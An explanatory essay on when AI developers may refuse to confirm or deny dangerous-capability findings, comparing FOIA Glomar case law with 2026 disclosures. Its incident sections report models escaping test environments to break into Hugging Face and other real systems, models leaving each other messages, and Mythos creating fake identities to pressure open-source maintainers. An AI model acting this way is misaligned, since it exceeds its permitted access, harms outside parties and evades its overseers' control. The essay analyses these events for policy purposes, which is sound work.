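# When AI Developers May Justifiably Refuse to Confirm or Deny Dangerous Capability Findings

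## What does it mean to neither confirm nor deny a finding?

To neither confirm nor deny a finding is to decline to say whether it exists. Companies have used the phrase for more than a century. The Boston and Maine Railroad told the *Boston Globe* in 1911 that it would "neither confirm nor deny" reports about its plans, and Ford gave the same answer in 1916 about a price cut on the Model T. When a US government agency gives this reply to someone who has requested its records, lawyers call it a Glomar response, after a CIA salvage ship. Developers of large AI models now have reason to consider the same reply, because some of what they learn from testing models before release could help an attacker.

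Suppose a reporter hears from a former employee that a developer's unreleased model can break into a water utility's control system without human help. The reporter asks the press office whether the company's tests found this, and a spokesperson answers, "We neither confirm nor deny findings about models we have not released." The reporter still doesn't know whether the testers found the ability, looked for it and didn't find it, or never tested for it.

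Something similar happened in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that anyone could read a store of its unpublished files, including what appeared to be a draft blog post announcing a new model. A security researcher who reviewed the material for Fortune counted close to 3,000 unpublished items linked to the company's blog. Anthropic shut off public searches of the store and confirmed that it was testing the model, called Mythos. Refusing to confirm would have gained Anthropic little, because a reporter had already read the draft. The invented case is harder because the reporter has only a rumour.

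A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance in the developer's safety policy, that requires stronger safeguards. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. Developers often justify leaving something out of a system card by citing an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information. For example, publishing the steps of a working attack on a water utility could help someone attack one.

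### Six possible replies

The most open of the spokesperson's other choices was to confirm that the model did it and release the test, the results and the record of every command the model typed. The reporter would then know that the finding exists and what it consists of, and could ask an expert to check the material, but anyone who wants to attack a water utility could read it too.

A developer that discloses a finding with redactions releases most of it but removes the dangerous part, perhaps the commands that opened a control system. A reporter can still see where the gaps are and learn from them. For example, a blacked-out page under a heading about chlorine pumps reveals what the page is about.

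Some omissions are unmarked, and readers are less likely to notice them than redactions. When Anthropic published a system card for Mythos in April 2026, it wrote that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against general release. Euronews (2026) described one test from the card, in which testers told the model to break out of a sealed computing environment and find a way to send a message, and it succeeded. Despite this disclosure, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objected that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. She also said that withholding the model even from independent evaluation kept experts from validating the claims. Another commentator in the same article thought the claims looked "substantial".

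A developer can also confirm that its tests found a serious ability of this kind but refuse to describe it. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in December 2026, when they confirmed that their models had found weaknesses in internet cryptography but would not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The reporter in the invented exchange would learn that there is something to worry about but would have to take the developer's word for how much. A utility manager who read the story could still ask for an inspection.

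Taken at face value, a refusal to confirm or deny means only that the developer considers the answer, whichever it is, too sensitive to give. It gives the reporter no information about whether the finding exists. Readers seldom take the refusal at face value, however, and what they can reasonably infer from it depends on whether the developer gives the same reply when it has found nothing.

Silence differs from a refusal to confirm or deny, though a news story may report both in the same way. An email may go unanswered because the developer chose not to reply, because the press officer does not know the answer, or because the inbox is full, and the reporter cannot tell which. A refusal at least commits the developer to a position that people can ask it to justify. Silence also leaves public discussion to others. By 30 November 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had commented on rumours of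 a code-breaking discovery, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). Two days earlier, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) had described "feverish speculation" about what might fall next and what the companies might be keeping to themselves.

The last possibility is a false denial, in which the company says the model cannot do something that its tests showed it can do. A half-truth is similar, but it is literally true and misleads because of what it leaves out. "None of the models we offer can do this" would be a half-truth here, since the reporter asked about a model the company does not yet offer. Either answer leaves the reporter believing something false, while a refusal leaves the reporter aware of not knowing. Much of the moral case for allowing refusals rests on this difference,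 because a developer can then keep a secret worth keeping without lying.

### The fact of existence and the content

A developer that admits a finding but withholds the details protects the finding's content, while one that refuses to confirm or deny it protects the fact of its existence. In the water utility case, the content is which controller the model attacked, by what steps, and how often it succeeded. The fact of existence is that the testers found such an ability at all.

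Most arguments for secrecy concern the details of a finding, such as the steps of an attack, which an attacker could repeat. Someone who learns only that the steps exist still has to work them out, so a developer worried about the steps can confirm the finding and withhold them. Refusing to confirm or deny the finding requires a further argument, that revealing whether it exists would itself do harm. The distinction matters because someone can accept everything developers claim about the danger of attack recipes and still reject this further argument. US law on government records makes the same distinction. An agency must ordinarily tell a requester whether it found the records, even if it withholds them, and may refuse to say only where a truthful answer about their existence could cause harm.

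A denial can also do harm. If a company announces that it has detected no intrusion while an intruder is inside its systems, the intruder learns that nobody has noticed. This is why the phrase "neither confirm nor deny" covers denials as well as confirmations, and a developer that uses it must be as ready to withhold one as the other.

The line between a finding's existence and its content is also less sharp than the example suggests, because it depends on how specific the question is. Answering yes to "did your tests find anything dangerous?" reveals almost nothing, but answering yes to "can the model enter this brand of controller through its maintenance port?" reveals much of what an attacker would want to know. With enough narrow questions, a reporter could learn the content of a finding by asking only whether something exists.

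People who mean only to confirm that a finding exists can end up revealing something about its content. *Kobeissi says Anthropic's cryptography result is 'very significant'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had obtained an unpublished Anthropic result, as writing "Yes, there is a result" and declining to share more before publication. Kobeissi then added that it did not concern RSA, the algorithm behind much of the web's security. He was trying to calm a rumour, and it is hard to see what harm the remark did, but it did reveal something about the result's content. A developer that intends to admit findings and withhold the rest, or to refuse altogether, has to decide beforehand how general a question must be before it will answer.

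### Evaluation results, incidents and breaches

The water utility case concerns an evaluation result, which is what a developer learns by testing a model. Real results are often less definite than yes or no. In a news report that US Representative Ted Lieu's office republished, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its then unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical" capability, a level that involves launching cyberattacks. If a reporter had asked whether Astra could carry out such attacks, OpenAI could not have answered yes or no, but its inability to rule out Critical capability was still a finding of obvious public interest.

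An incident is something harmful or unauthorised that a model has actually done. The same news report covers two incidents. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system, after an independent testing company misconfigured its set-up and the model reached the internet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said that Mythos had created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source software project. Unlike a test result, an incident may affect people outside the company, and others besides the developer may know about it. Even if Anthropic had refused to discuss the fake identities, the institute would still have been free to describe them.

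The difference between a test result and an incident can be small. Mythos escaped its sealed environment because the testers had told it to try, so its escape counts as an evaluation result. Meta's model escaped because of someone's mistake and ended up in a stranger's computer system.

In a security breach, an outsider gets into the developer's systems or obtains a model without permission, so the intruder knows before the company does. Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *AI model raises security risks, prompting release concerns, reports say*. At first, the company may know only that somebody claims to have got in. It cannot then truthfully confirm or deny the breach, and "we are investigating" is an honest reply. But a company can also use that reply as a polite refusal long after the investigators have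 their answer, and outsiders have little means of telling when this happens. Breaches can also overlap with the other categories, as in March 2026, when a security lapse left files unsecured and revealed to the public that Mythos existed.

### Different answers for different audiences

The spokesperson in the invented exchange was speaking to the public, but a colleague may have been giving a government department every detail that same afternoon.

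Governments are a natural first contact because they can warn others, give orders and bring in their own experts. In its joint statement with Anthropic on the cryptography findings, OpenAI said the two companies had reported promptly to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". Affected parties, those a finding puts at risk, can protect themselves if they hear about it early enough. PBS reported that Anthropic gave access to Mythos to more than 40 technology companies, including some rivals, so that they could look for vulnerabilities, but not to the public. The owner of the system that Meta's model entered and the water utility are more directly affected.

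Outside evaluators need the content of a finding more than anyone, because they must check whether the developer tested properly and described the results fairly. Khlaaf's objection is, in effect, that Anthropic gave them too little.

Investors are an awkward case. They cannot repair anything, but they want to know whether a costly model will ever go on sale and what lawsuits it may bring, and they react to hints. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared as investors tried to make sense of the encryption warnings. Telling a few investors something in confidence gives them an advantage over all the others, whereas a developer can confide in one water utility without being very unfair to other water utilities.

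Finally, the public is least able to act on a finding but perhaps has the broadest interest in it, since people must decide whether to trust these companies and what rules to demand for them. The public also hears from people the developer does not control. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a widening gap between AI's power and human control. A press office can refuse to confirm what such sources describe, but it cannot prevent publication.

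A developer that refuses to answer the reporter may still have given the utility the full attack, so that engineers could fix the vulnerability, and let an outside evaluator confirm that the test was sound. Or it may have told nobody. The reporter gets the same reply in both cases, though most people would judge the two companies very differently.

The law on government records also doesn't settle the matter for a private company, which has no general duty to answer a reporter. The question is when a developer may justifiably refuse to tell a particular audience even that a dangerous finding exists, given that it could instead admit the finding and withhold its content.

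## What do AI developers now say about dangerous capabilities, incidents and breaches?

When large developers had something dangerous to report in 2025 and 2026, they usually admitted that it existed but withheld some details. The refusals on record are mostly refusals to give names, such as which company a model broke into or which unreleased model did it. Cases in which a developer refused to say whether a finding existed are hard to find. This is weaker evidence of openness than it seems, because findings that developers kept secret and nobody leaked would not be on record.

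### Evaluation results

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies, nine of which set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. At the Critical level, where a model could create an unprecedented threat, OpenAI must have safeguards during development too.

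OpenAI reported Astra's approach to the Critical level almost as it happened. On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It said it wanted to be transparent with the public and with security specialists about a possible shift. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the level, the first OpenAI model to do so. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

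OpenAI gave several results in support. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included the answers, OpenAI built an internal version from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, Astra also took over a computer by preparing a file that the computer's browser opened, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

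OpenAI described its newer test set but kept it internal. Such a set stays useful only while its contents stay out of training data. OpenAI did not describe the two new flaws, which it was still reporting to the software's maintainers. It also did not name the browser or the operating system. It gave no reason, though the obvious one is that they may still have needed fixing. It left further details of its testing to the system card, which it published with the model two days later and has since revised.

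An outsider could not fully check the rating from what OpenAI published on 1 September, because the definition requires success against "many" critical systems and the examples involved only V8, one browser and one operating system. This gap matters less here because OpenAI was admitting to a danger and had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over it. A developer has more to gain from overstating its case when it says its model falls short of a threshold.

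Admitting to a dangerous capability can also be good for business. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* described them as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe enough. A Critical rating can make OpenAI look careful to regulators and Astra look powerful to investors. OpenAI's willingness to announce that rating is therefore weak evidence that it would announce a finding that was only embarrassing.

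Anthropic's policy at the time had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it could substantially improve the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. In 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous capabilities of this kind and that the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the level of concern. Like OpenAI with its "cannot rule out", Anthropic told the public about a possible danger before it was sure.

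### Incidents during testing

The best-documented incident is the intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some models that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They reached the internet through flaws in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke in, ran code on dozens of its servers and took some private data.

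Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own models, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials the models had collected. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them, so OpenAI realised the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

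Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counted from the start of the intrusion. OpenAI told Hugging Face one day after making the connection. One day is quick, but it is the fair measure only if OpenAI could not have known sooner, and its later account suggests that it could have. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen models leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI closed the holes it knew of and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the models were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier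 response. It said that the leaders handling the July outage had not known about the message board or understood its significance.

OpenAI disclosed the events of May and June in stages. Its first announcement (OpenAI, 2026) did not mention them. It covered many of them in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) compiles a list of dates from that talk. The list includes the models' attacks on Artifactory in May and June, but not the least flattering facts, the staff's observation in May and the alarm of 27 June, which OpenAI described three weeks later. The delay may have been innocent, since it takes time to reconstruct what thousands of test runs did, and OpenAI had called its first findings preliminary and said it was sharing them early to help defenders. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay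 was due to investigation and how much to reluctance.

Independent reviewers could not settle that either, because the missed warnings fell outside the dates they were asked to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to analyse only the part of the incident from 7 to 13 July.

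OpenAI was also careful about which models it connected with the attack. It first named GPT-5.6 Sol but not the other model, which was more capable and unreleased. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the company had spoken of "a combination of models" and had mentioned two of them, which confirmed two without ruling out a third. On 28 July OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report put the number of models in that intrusion at two, but it also disclosed that a third, from the same family as Astra, had used material left over from the attack to regain administrator control of Artifactory inside OpenAI on 19 July. OpenAI stressed that this model was distinct from Astra and not intended for release. The July statement was true, but readers could easily have taken it to cover more than it did.

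On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported two further incidents that happened while outside organisations were testing its models. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given models internet access to download tools for attacking a simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's model had left in public, and made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. AISI found no sign that anyone had connected to the server. OpenAI referred to the other developer only as "another lab", but AISI's *Incident Report* identifies it as Anthropic. The report attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. All 19 occurred in 10 of 122 runs.

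The other incident involved Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Irregular invented a target for an exercise without noticing that a real website had the same name, and connected the exercise to the internet by mistake. An OpenAI model then broke into the real site. OpenAI explained the error and the kind of flaw the model had exploited, but did not name the site or give the date.

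OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases of its own. It searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved tests by Irregular. A spokesperson declined to identify the victims, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts to protect those organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts that its first search had missed.

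| Incident | Event (2026) | Developer knew | Published | From event to publication | From knowledge to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8–10 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI model, AISI's tests | 25–28 July | 3 August | 4 August | 7–10 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI model, Irregular's tests | Not given | 29 July | 4 August | Unknown | 6 days |
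| Three Claude incidents | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Fourth Claude incident | January | August | After 31 August | At least 7 months | Not given |

Where the dates are known, the companies published within a week of learning what had happened. Most of the delay came before anyone noticed, so a legal deadline that runs from discovery would not have made the January incident public any sooner. This delay also makes denials less reliable. If a reporter had asked Anthropic in June whether its models had ever broken into a real company, an honest spokesperson could have said that the company knew of no such case, and the reporter would have wrongly concluded that there had been none.

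Publishing quickly made Anthropic's first account less accurate. In July the company wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. It later retracted much of this, after further experiments suggested that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that its targets were real. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on its statements, and explained that it had limited its first analysis to publish quickly. It also promised clear criteria for what it will report in future and when. The mistake is a stronger reason to label early accounts as provisional than to delay them. If OpenAI had waited for a finished report, Anthropic might not have looked for its own incidents until much later.

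### Breaches of the companies themselves

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that Anthropic confirmed limited access. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), the exposed material included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages. Anthropic said that customers' conversations with Claude, source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were untouched. It also said that its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had closed off the access the same day. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*,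 described how the two sides still disagreed about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral had broken Anthropic's rules for outside researchers.

OpenAI handled an earlier breach differently. The New York Times revealed in July 2024 that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the police either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

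The two cases differ in who else knew, so they don't necessarily show progress. Cathedral's researchers, like the reporter who had read the Mythos draft, could publish regardless of what Anthropic said. In 2023 the only outsider who knew was the hacker, who apparently kept quiet. The unauthorised access to Mythos in April 2026 was more like the Cathedral case, since Bloomberg broke the story and had screenshots and a live demonstration to support it, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) noted. In all three cases the public heard first from someone other than the company, so the cases are poor evidence of what either company would do today about a breach that no outsider was ready to describe.

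### The quality of the reports

A developer can publish a lot about a finding and still leave readers unable to judge it. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on biological and cyber dangers, and found that the published results mostly did not justify the conclusion that a model was safe enough. OpenAI treated success on professional-level hacking exercises as a sign of dangerous ability. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, yet OpenAI concluded that the system was not dangerous and never said what score would have changed that conclusion. DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities and published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

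The essay's other complaint is about *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform at its best, for example by giving it suitable tools or several attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. When DeepMind recalculated a score on an AI research task to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. Stein-Perlman admits picking these examples because they were bad, and says that companies disclose too little for a systematic study. These examples show that the method can change a result greatly, but not how often developers choose badly.

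A reader who commented on the essay offered a partial defence, arguing that tests of that period did not require a model to remember and learn over long tasks, as making a weapon would. A high score might therefore overstate the danger, and a company could reasonably set a high threshold for concern. That may be right, but a company with this reasoning could have explained it. The usual reasons for secrecy do not justify the omission either. A biology test question might help someone make a weapon, and an undisclosed software flaw would help a hacker, but neither person would be helped by knowing what score would have worried the company or how many attempts it allowed the model.

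Developers have a better argument for keeping the thresholds themselves loose. Microsoft, for example, defends qualitative thresholds in its safety policy by arguing that the understanding of AI risk is still changing and a company needs to be able to adapt. But loose thresholds make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

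Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and that nuclear power is a demanding standard. But they calculated that a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 51%, so most could do much better by using practices that already exist. Their study measures whether a policy contains a commitment, which involves some subjective judgement, and a company may do more or less than it has promised in writing.

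The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring openness. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, partly by surveying them. Seven outside experts graded the companies. Overall grades ran from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. For information sharing, Anthropic received B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind B-, Meta D+, and the other five D or D-. The three leading companies did better on information sharing than on any other part of the index.

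However, only two of the grade's ten indicators concern risks and incidents. The others include whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models, what it says about proposed laws, and whether it answered the institute's survey. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so the grades don't reflect how OpenAI or Anthropic reported that summer's incidents.

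## When do US courts let an agency refuse to say whether records exist?

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a US federal agency's records and sue if the agency withholds them or refuses to confirm or deny that they exist. Judges have therefore spent fifty years deciding when an agency can keep even the existence of a record secret. Most of the leading decisions come from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

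### The Glomar Explorer

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank northwest of Hawaii, in water about three miles deep. The Soviet navy could not find the wreck, but the US Navy did, and the CIA asked the billionaire Howard Hughes for a ship that could lift it. The cover story was that the ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, would mine manganese from the ocean floor. In the summer of 1974 its crew gripped the submarine with claws and winched it about halfway up before it broke, and only the front third reached the surface. Judge Wilkey (1981), in *Military Audit Project v. Casey*, took this account from press reports because the government had still not confirmed what the ship was for.

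The story got out after burglars broke into a Hughes office and opened a safe that held documents about the project. The *Los Angeles Times* printed a garbled version in February 1975. CIA officials persuaded other newspapers, magazines and television networks to hold the story in return for briefings, but the columnist Jack Anderson reported it on 18 March. President Ford discussed a response with his advisers the next day. Unredacted (2012), a blog about government secrecy, describes a declassified record of the meeting. According to the record, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to confirm the story because the operation was a "marvel".

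The government refused to confirm it. Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, later explained why in a sworn written statement. He argued that countries know others spy on them and can overlook it, but they cannot ignore a rival's official admission of an operation against them. On this view, an admission could do harm even after newspapers had printed the facts.

Harriet Phillippi, then the Washington correspondent of *Rolling Stone*, asked the CIA for records of its efforts to keep journalists quiet about a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*. The CIA answered that whether such records existed was itself secret, since the answer would reveal whether the agency had any connection with the ship. It sent the trial judge two sealed affidavits, and the judge ruled in its favour without letting Phillippi's lawyer help examine them.

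The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling. In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Judge Wright (1976) compared Phillippi to someone who had asked to see a document that said either "yes, we have such records" or "no, we do not". The trial judge had no other document to inspect, and so might have to read secret affidavits alone, with nobody to point out their weaknesses. Before the judge could consider anything in private, the CIA therefore had to file a public affidavit explaining "in as much detail as is possible" why it could neither confirm nor deny that the records existed, and Phillippi had to have a chance to test it.

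Phillippi had not disputed that an agency may sometimes refuse to say whether records exist, so the case that gave the Glomar response its name settled how an agency must defend such a refusal but not when one is justified. One judge dissented, arguing that the CIA need only cite a statute that excused it from disclosing its employees' functions. The majority answered that this reading would exempt the CIA from the Freedom of Information Act completely. Wright also thought that the CIA might change its position if it had to argue in public, since it had already revised its reasons once during the case. Phillippi never got all the records she wanted. In June 1981 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the CIA could withhold documents about its dealings with the press, according to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1981).

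A group called the Military Audit Project had meanwhile asked for the ship's contracts. The CIA and the Defense Department at first refused to say whether any existed. In 1975 a tax dispute in Los Angeles forced the government to acknowledge that it owned the ship. Scowcroft then swore that acknowledging which agencies were involved could "severely damage" foreign relations. In June 1977, after President Carter took office, the government acknowledged the CIA's role anyway and later released about 2,000 pages.

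The CIA still withheld the ship's purpose, its cost and the names of most of the contractors, and Wilkey upheld this. The group argued that everybody knew about the submarine. Wilkey replied that the mining story had once seemed plausible too, so the submarine story might be a second cover for something else, such as tapping an undersea cable. Even if the submarine story was true, he wrote, leaving Soviet intelligence unsure might have some advantage.

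That argument is hard to answer, but it would also justify secrecy about almost any project that had a cover story. The group also observed that the government had reported no harm to the companies it had already named. Wilkey thought such harm would be hard to prove, and that the real danger was other companies refusing secret work in future. He may have been right about the companies. But the government had predicted severe damage from an admission and then made that admission itself a year later, which is a reason to be cautious about such predictions. By 1992 the CIA was willing to acknowledge that it had found human remains aboard the submarine (Bennett, 2024).

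### The three parts of the test

To refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, an agency must show that one of the Freedom of Information Act's nine exemptions covers whether they exist. Agencies with secrets to protect mostly rely on Exemption 1, which covers information properly classified in the interest of defence or foreign policy, and Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute keeps secret.

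An agency can refuse to confirm or deny the existence of records for just part of a request. In a letter that the court quotes in *Pickering v. CIA* (2026), the CIA told a lawyer it could neither confirm nor deny having records of a "classified association" with the lawyer's client. Under this wording, the agency can still search for and release records of any open association.

The agency must also justify the refusal. Judge Henderson (2007) set out what this requires in *Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency*. Paul Wolf, a historical researcher, had asked for all CIA records about Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician assassinated in 1948. The CIA argued in an affidavit that revealing whether it had records on a particular foreigner would show other intelligence services where it directed its attention. The agency said this would also make people reluctant to become sources, even if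 the foreigner had been dead for decades, and could offend the foreign government.

An affidavit of this kind is enough if it gives reasonably specific reasons, nothing in the record contradicts it, there is no evidence of bad faith, and the predicted harm appears "logical" or "plausible". The agency bears the burden of proof, but in national security cases judges must give its affidavit substantial weight. Henderson accepted that individually harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined, a process known as *mosaic inference*, and the CIA's explanation met the standard.

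Finally, the agency must not already have made the fact public through an *official acknowledgment*, a specific public statement by the responsible body. The D.C. Circuit set three conditions in *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990). The earlier disclosure must be as specific as the information the requester wants, it must match that information, and it must have been official and documented, which excludes even widespread rumour. In *Fitzgibbon*, a congressional statement that revealed a CIA station in the 1960s did not help a requester who wanted records about the same station in the 1950s.

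Wolf was the first requester to use these conditions against a Glomar response in that court, and he partly succeeded. He found that the CIA's director, Admiral Hillenkoetter, had read aloud from agency dispatches mentioning Gaitán when he testified to Congress in 1948. The CIA could no longer refuse to say whether those dispatches existed, even though the testimony was more than fifty years old. The trial court had yet to decide whether the CIA must release their contents. Because the testimony officially acknowledged only those dispatches, the CIA could still refuse to say whether it had other records about Gaitán.

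### Whose statements count

Two later cases tested how much an official can say before a refusal stops being credible. In 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about the use of drones to kill people. The CIA refused to say whether it had any, because an answer would reveal whether it had at least an "intelligence interest" in drone strikes.

By then Leon Panetta, as director of the CIA, had called strikes in Pakistan very precise and "the only game in town" against al-Qaeda's leaders. During the case, President Obama discussed drone strikes in an online forum, and John Brennan, his counterterrorism adviser, announced that the United States used all its intelligence capabilities to carry them out. None of them had mentioned CIA documents. But in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Chief Judge Garland (2013) wrote that upholding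 the CIA's refusal would endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". He found it impossible to believe that an intelligence agency had no interest in the strikes, or that Panetta could vouch for their precision without seeing a single document.

An agency that loses its right to a complete refusal can still withhold a great deal. The CIA did not have to release anything at once. The case went back to the trial court, where an agency usually files a *Vaughn index*, a list describing each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. In another case, the CIA had proposed a "no number, no list" response, in which it would admit to having records but not say how many, of what kind or from what dates. Garland thought this could be legitimate in unusual circumstances, with a particularly persuasive affidavit. An agency could also list most of its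 records and refuse to confirm or deny whether it has records in a narrow category.

The second case arose from the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in his country's consulate in Istanbul in 2018. US intelligence agencies that learn of a specific threat to someone's life have a duty to warn that person, and must keep records of what they did about the threat. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists asked four agencies for any such records on Khashoggi. All four refused to confirm or deny having them, although a State Department spokesman had said "definitively" that the United States had no advance knowledge of Khashoggi's disappearance.

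Judge Katsas (2021), in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. Central Intelligence Agency*, held that an acknowledgment by the State Department did not bind the CIA or the other agencies, although one by the president or another part of the same department can bind an agency. Outsiders may doubt what an unrelated agency says, but a statement by the CIA about its own knowledge would remove those doubts. The court also accepted that either answer could do harm. If the agencies had records, they had probably been watching someone involved in the plot, and if they had none, an adversary would learn of a blind spot. The agencies also could not confirm that they had records when they did and refuse to answer only when they did not, because people would soon work out what a refusal meant.

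This reasoning deals better with what a foreign spy could learn than with fairness to the public. Under the rule, one department can assure people that nobody knew of a threat, while the agencies that would know refuse to release anything that could be used to check this. Human Rights Watch (2020) had argued to the court that the refusal served no legitimate security interest and prevented anyone from judging whether the agencies had met their duty to warn.

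### The NSA and Google

The closest precedent for AI developers concerns Google's dealings with the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's own systems. In January 2010, Google reported a cyberattack aimed mainly at the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It began encrypting all Gmail traffic by default and said it was working with "the relevant U.S. authorities". On 4 February, two newspapers reported that Google had contacted the NSA right after the attack.

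That same day the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the NSA for records of any cybersecurity agreement with Google, communications about Gmail, and any NSA role in Google's earlier failure to encrypt routinely. EPIC (2011) explained that an agreement might show the NSA developing technical standards that made it easier to spy on internet users. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any such records. EPIC sued, lost, and appealed.

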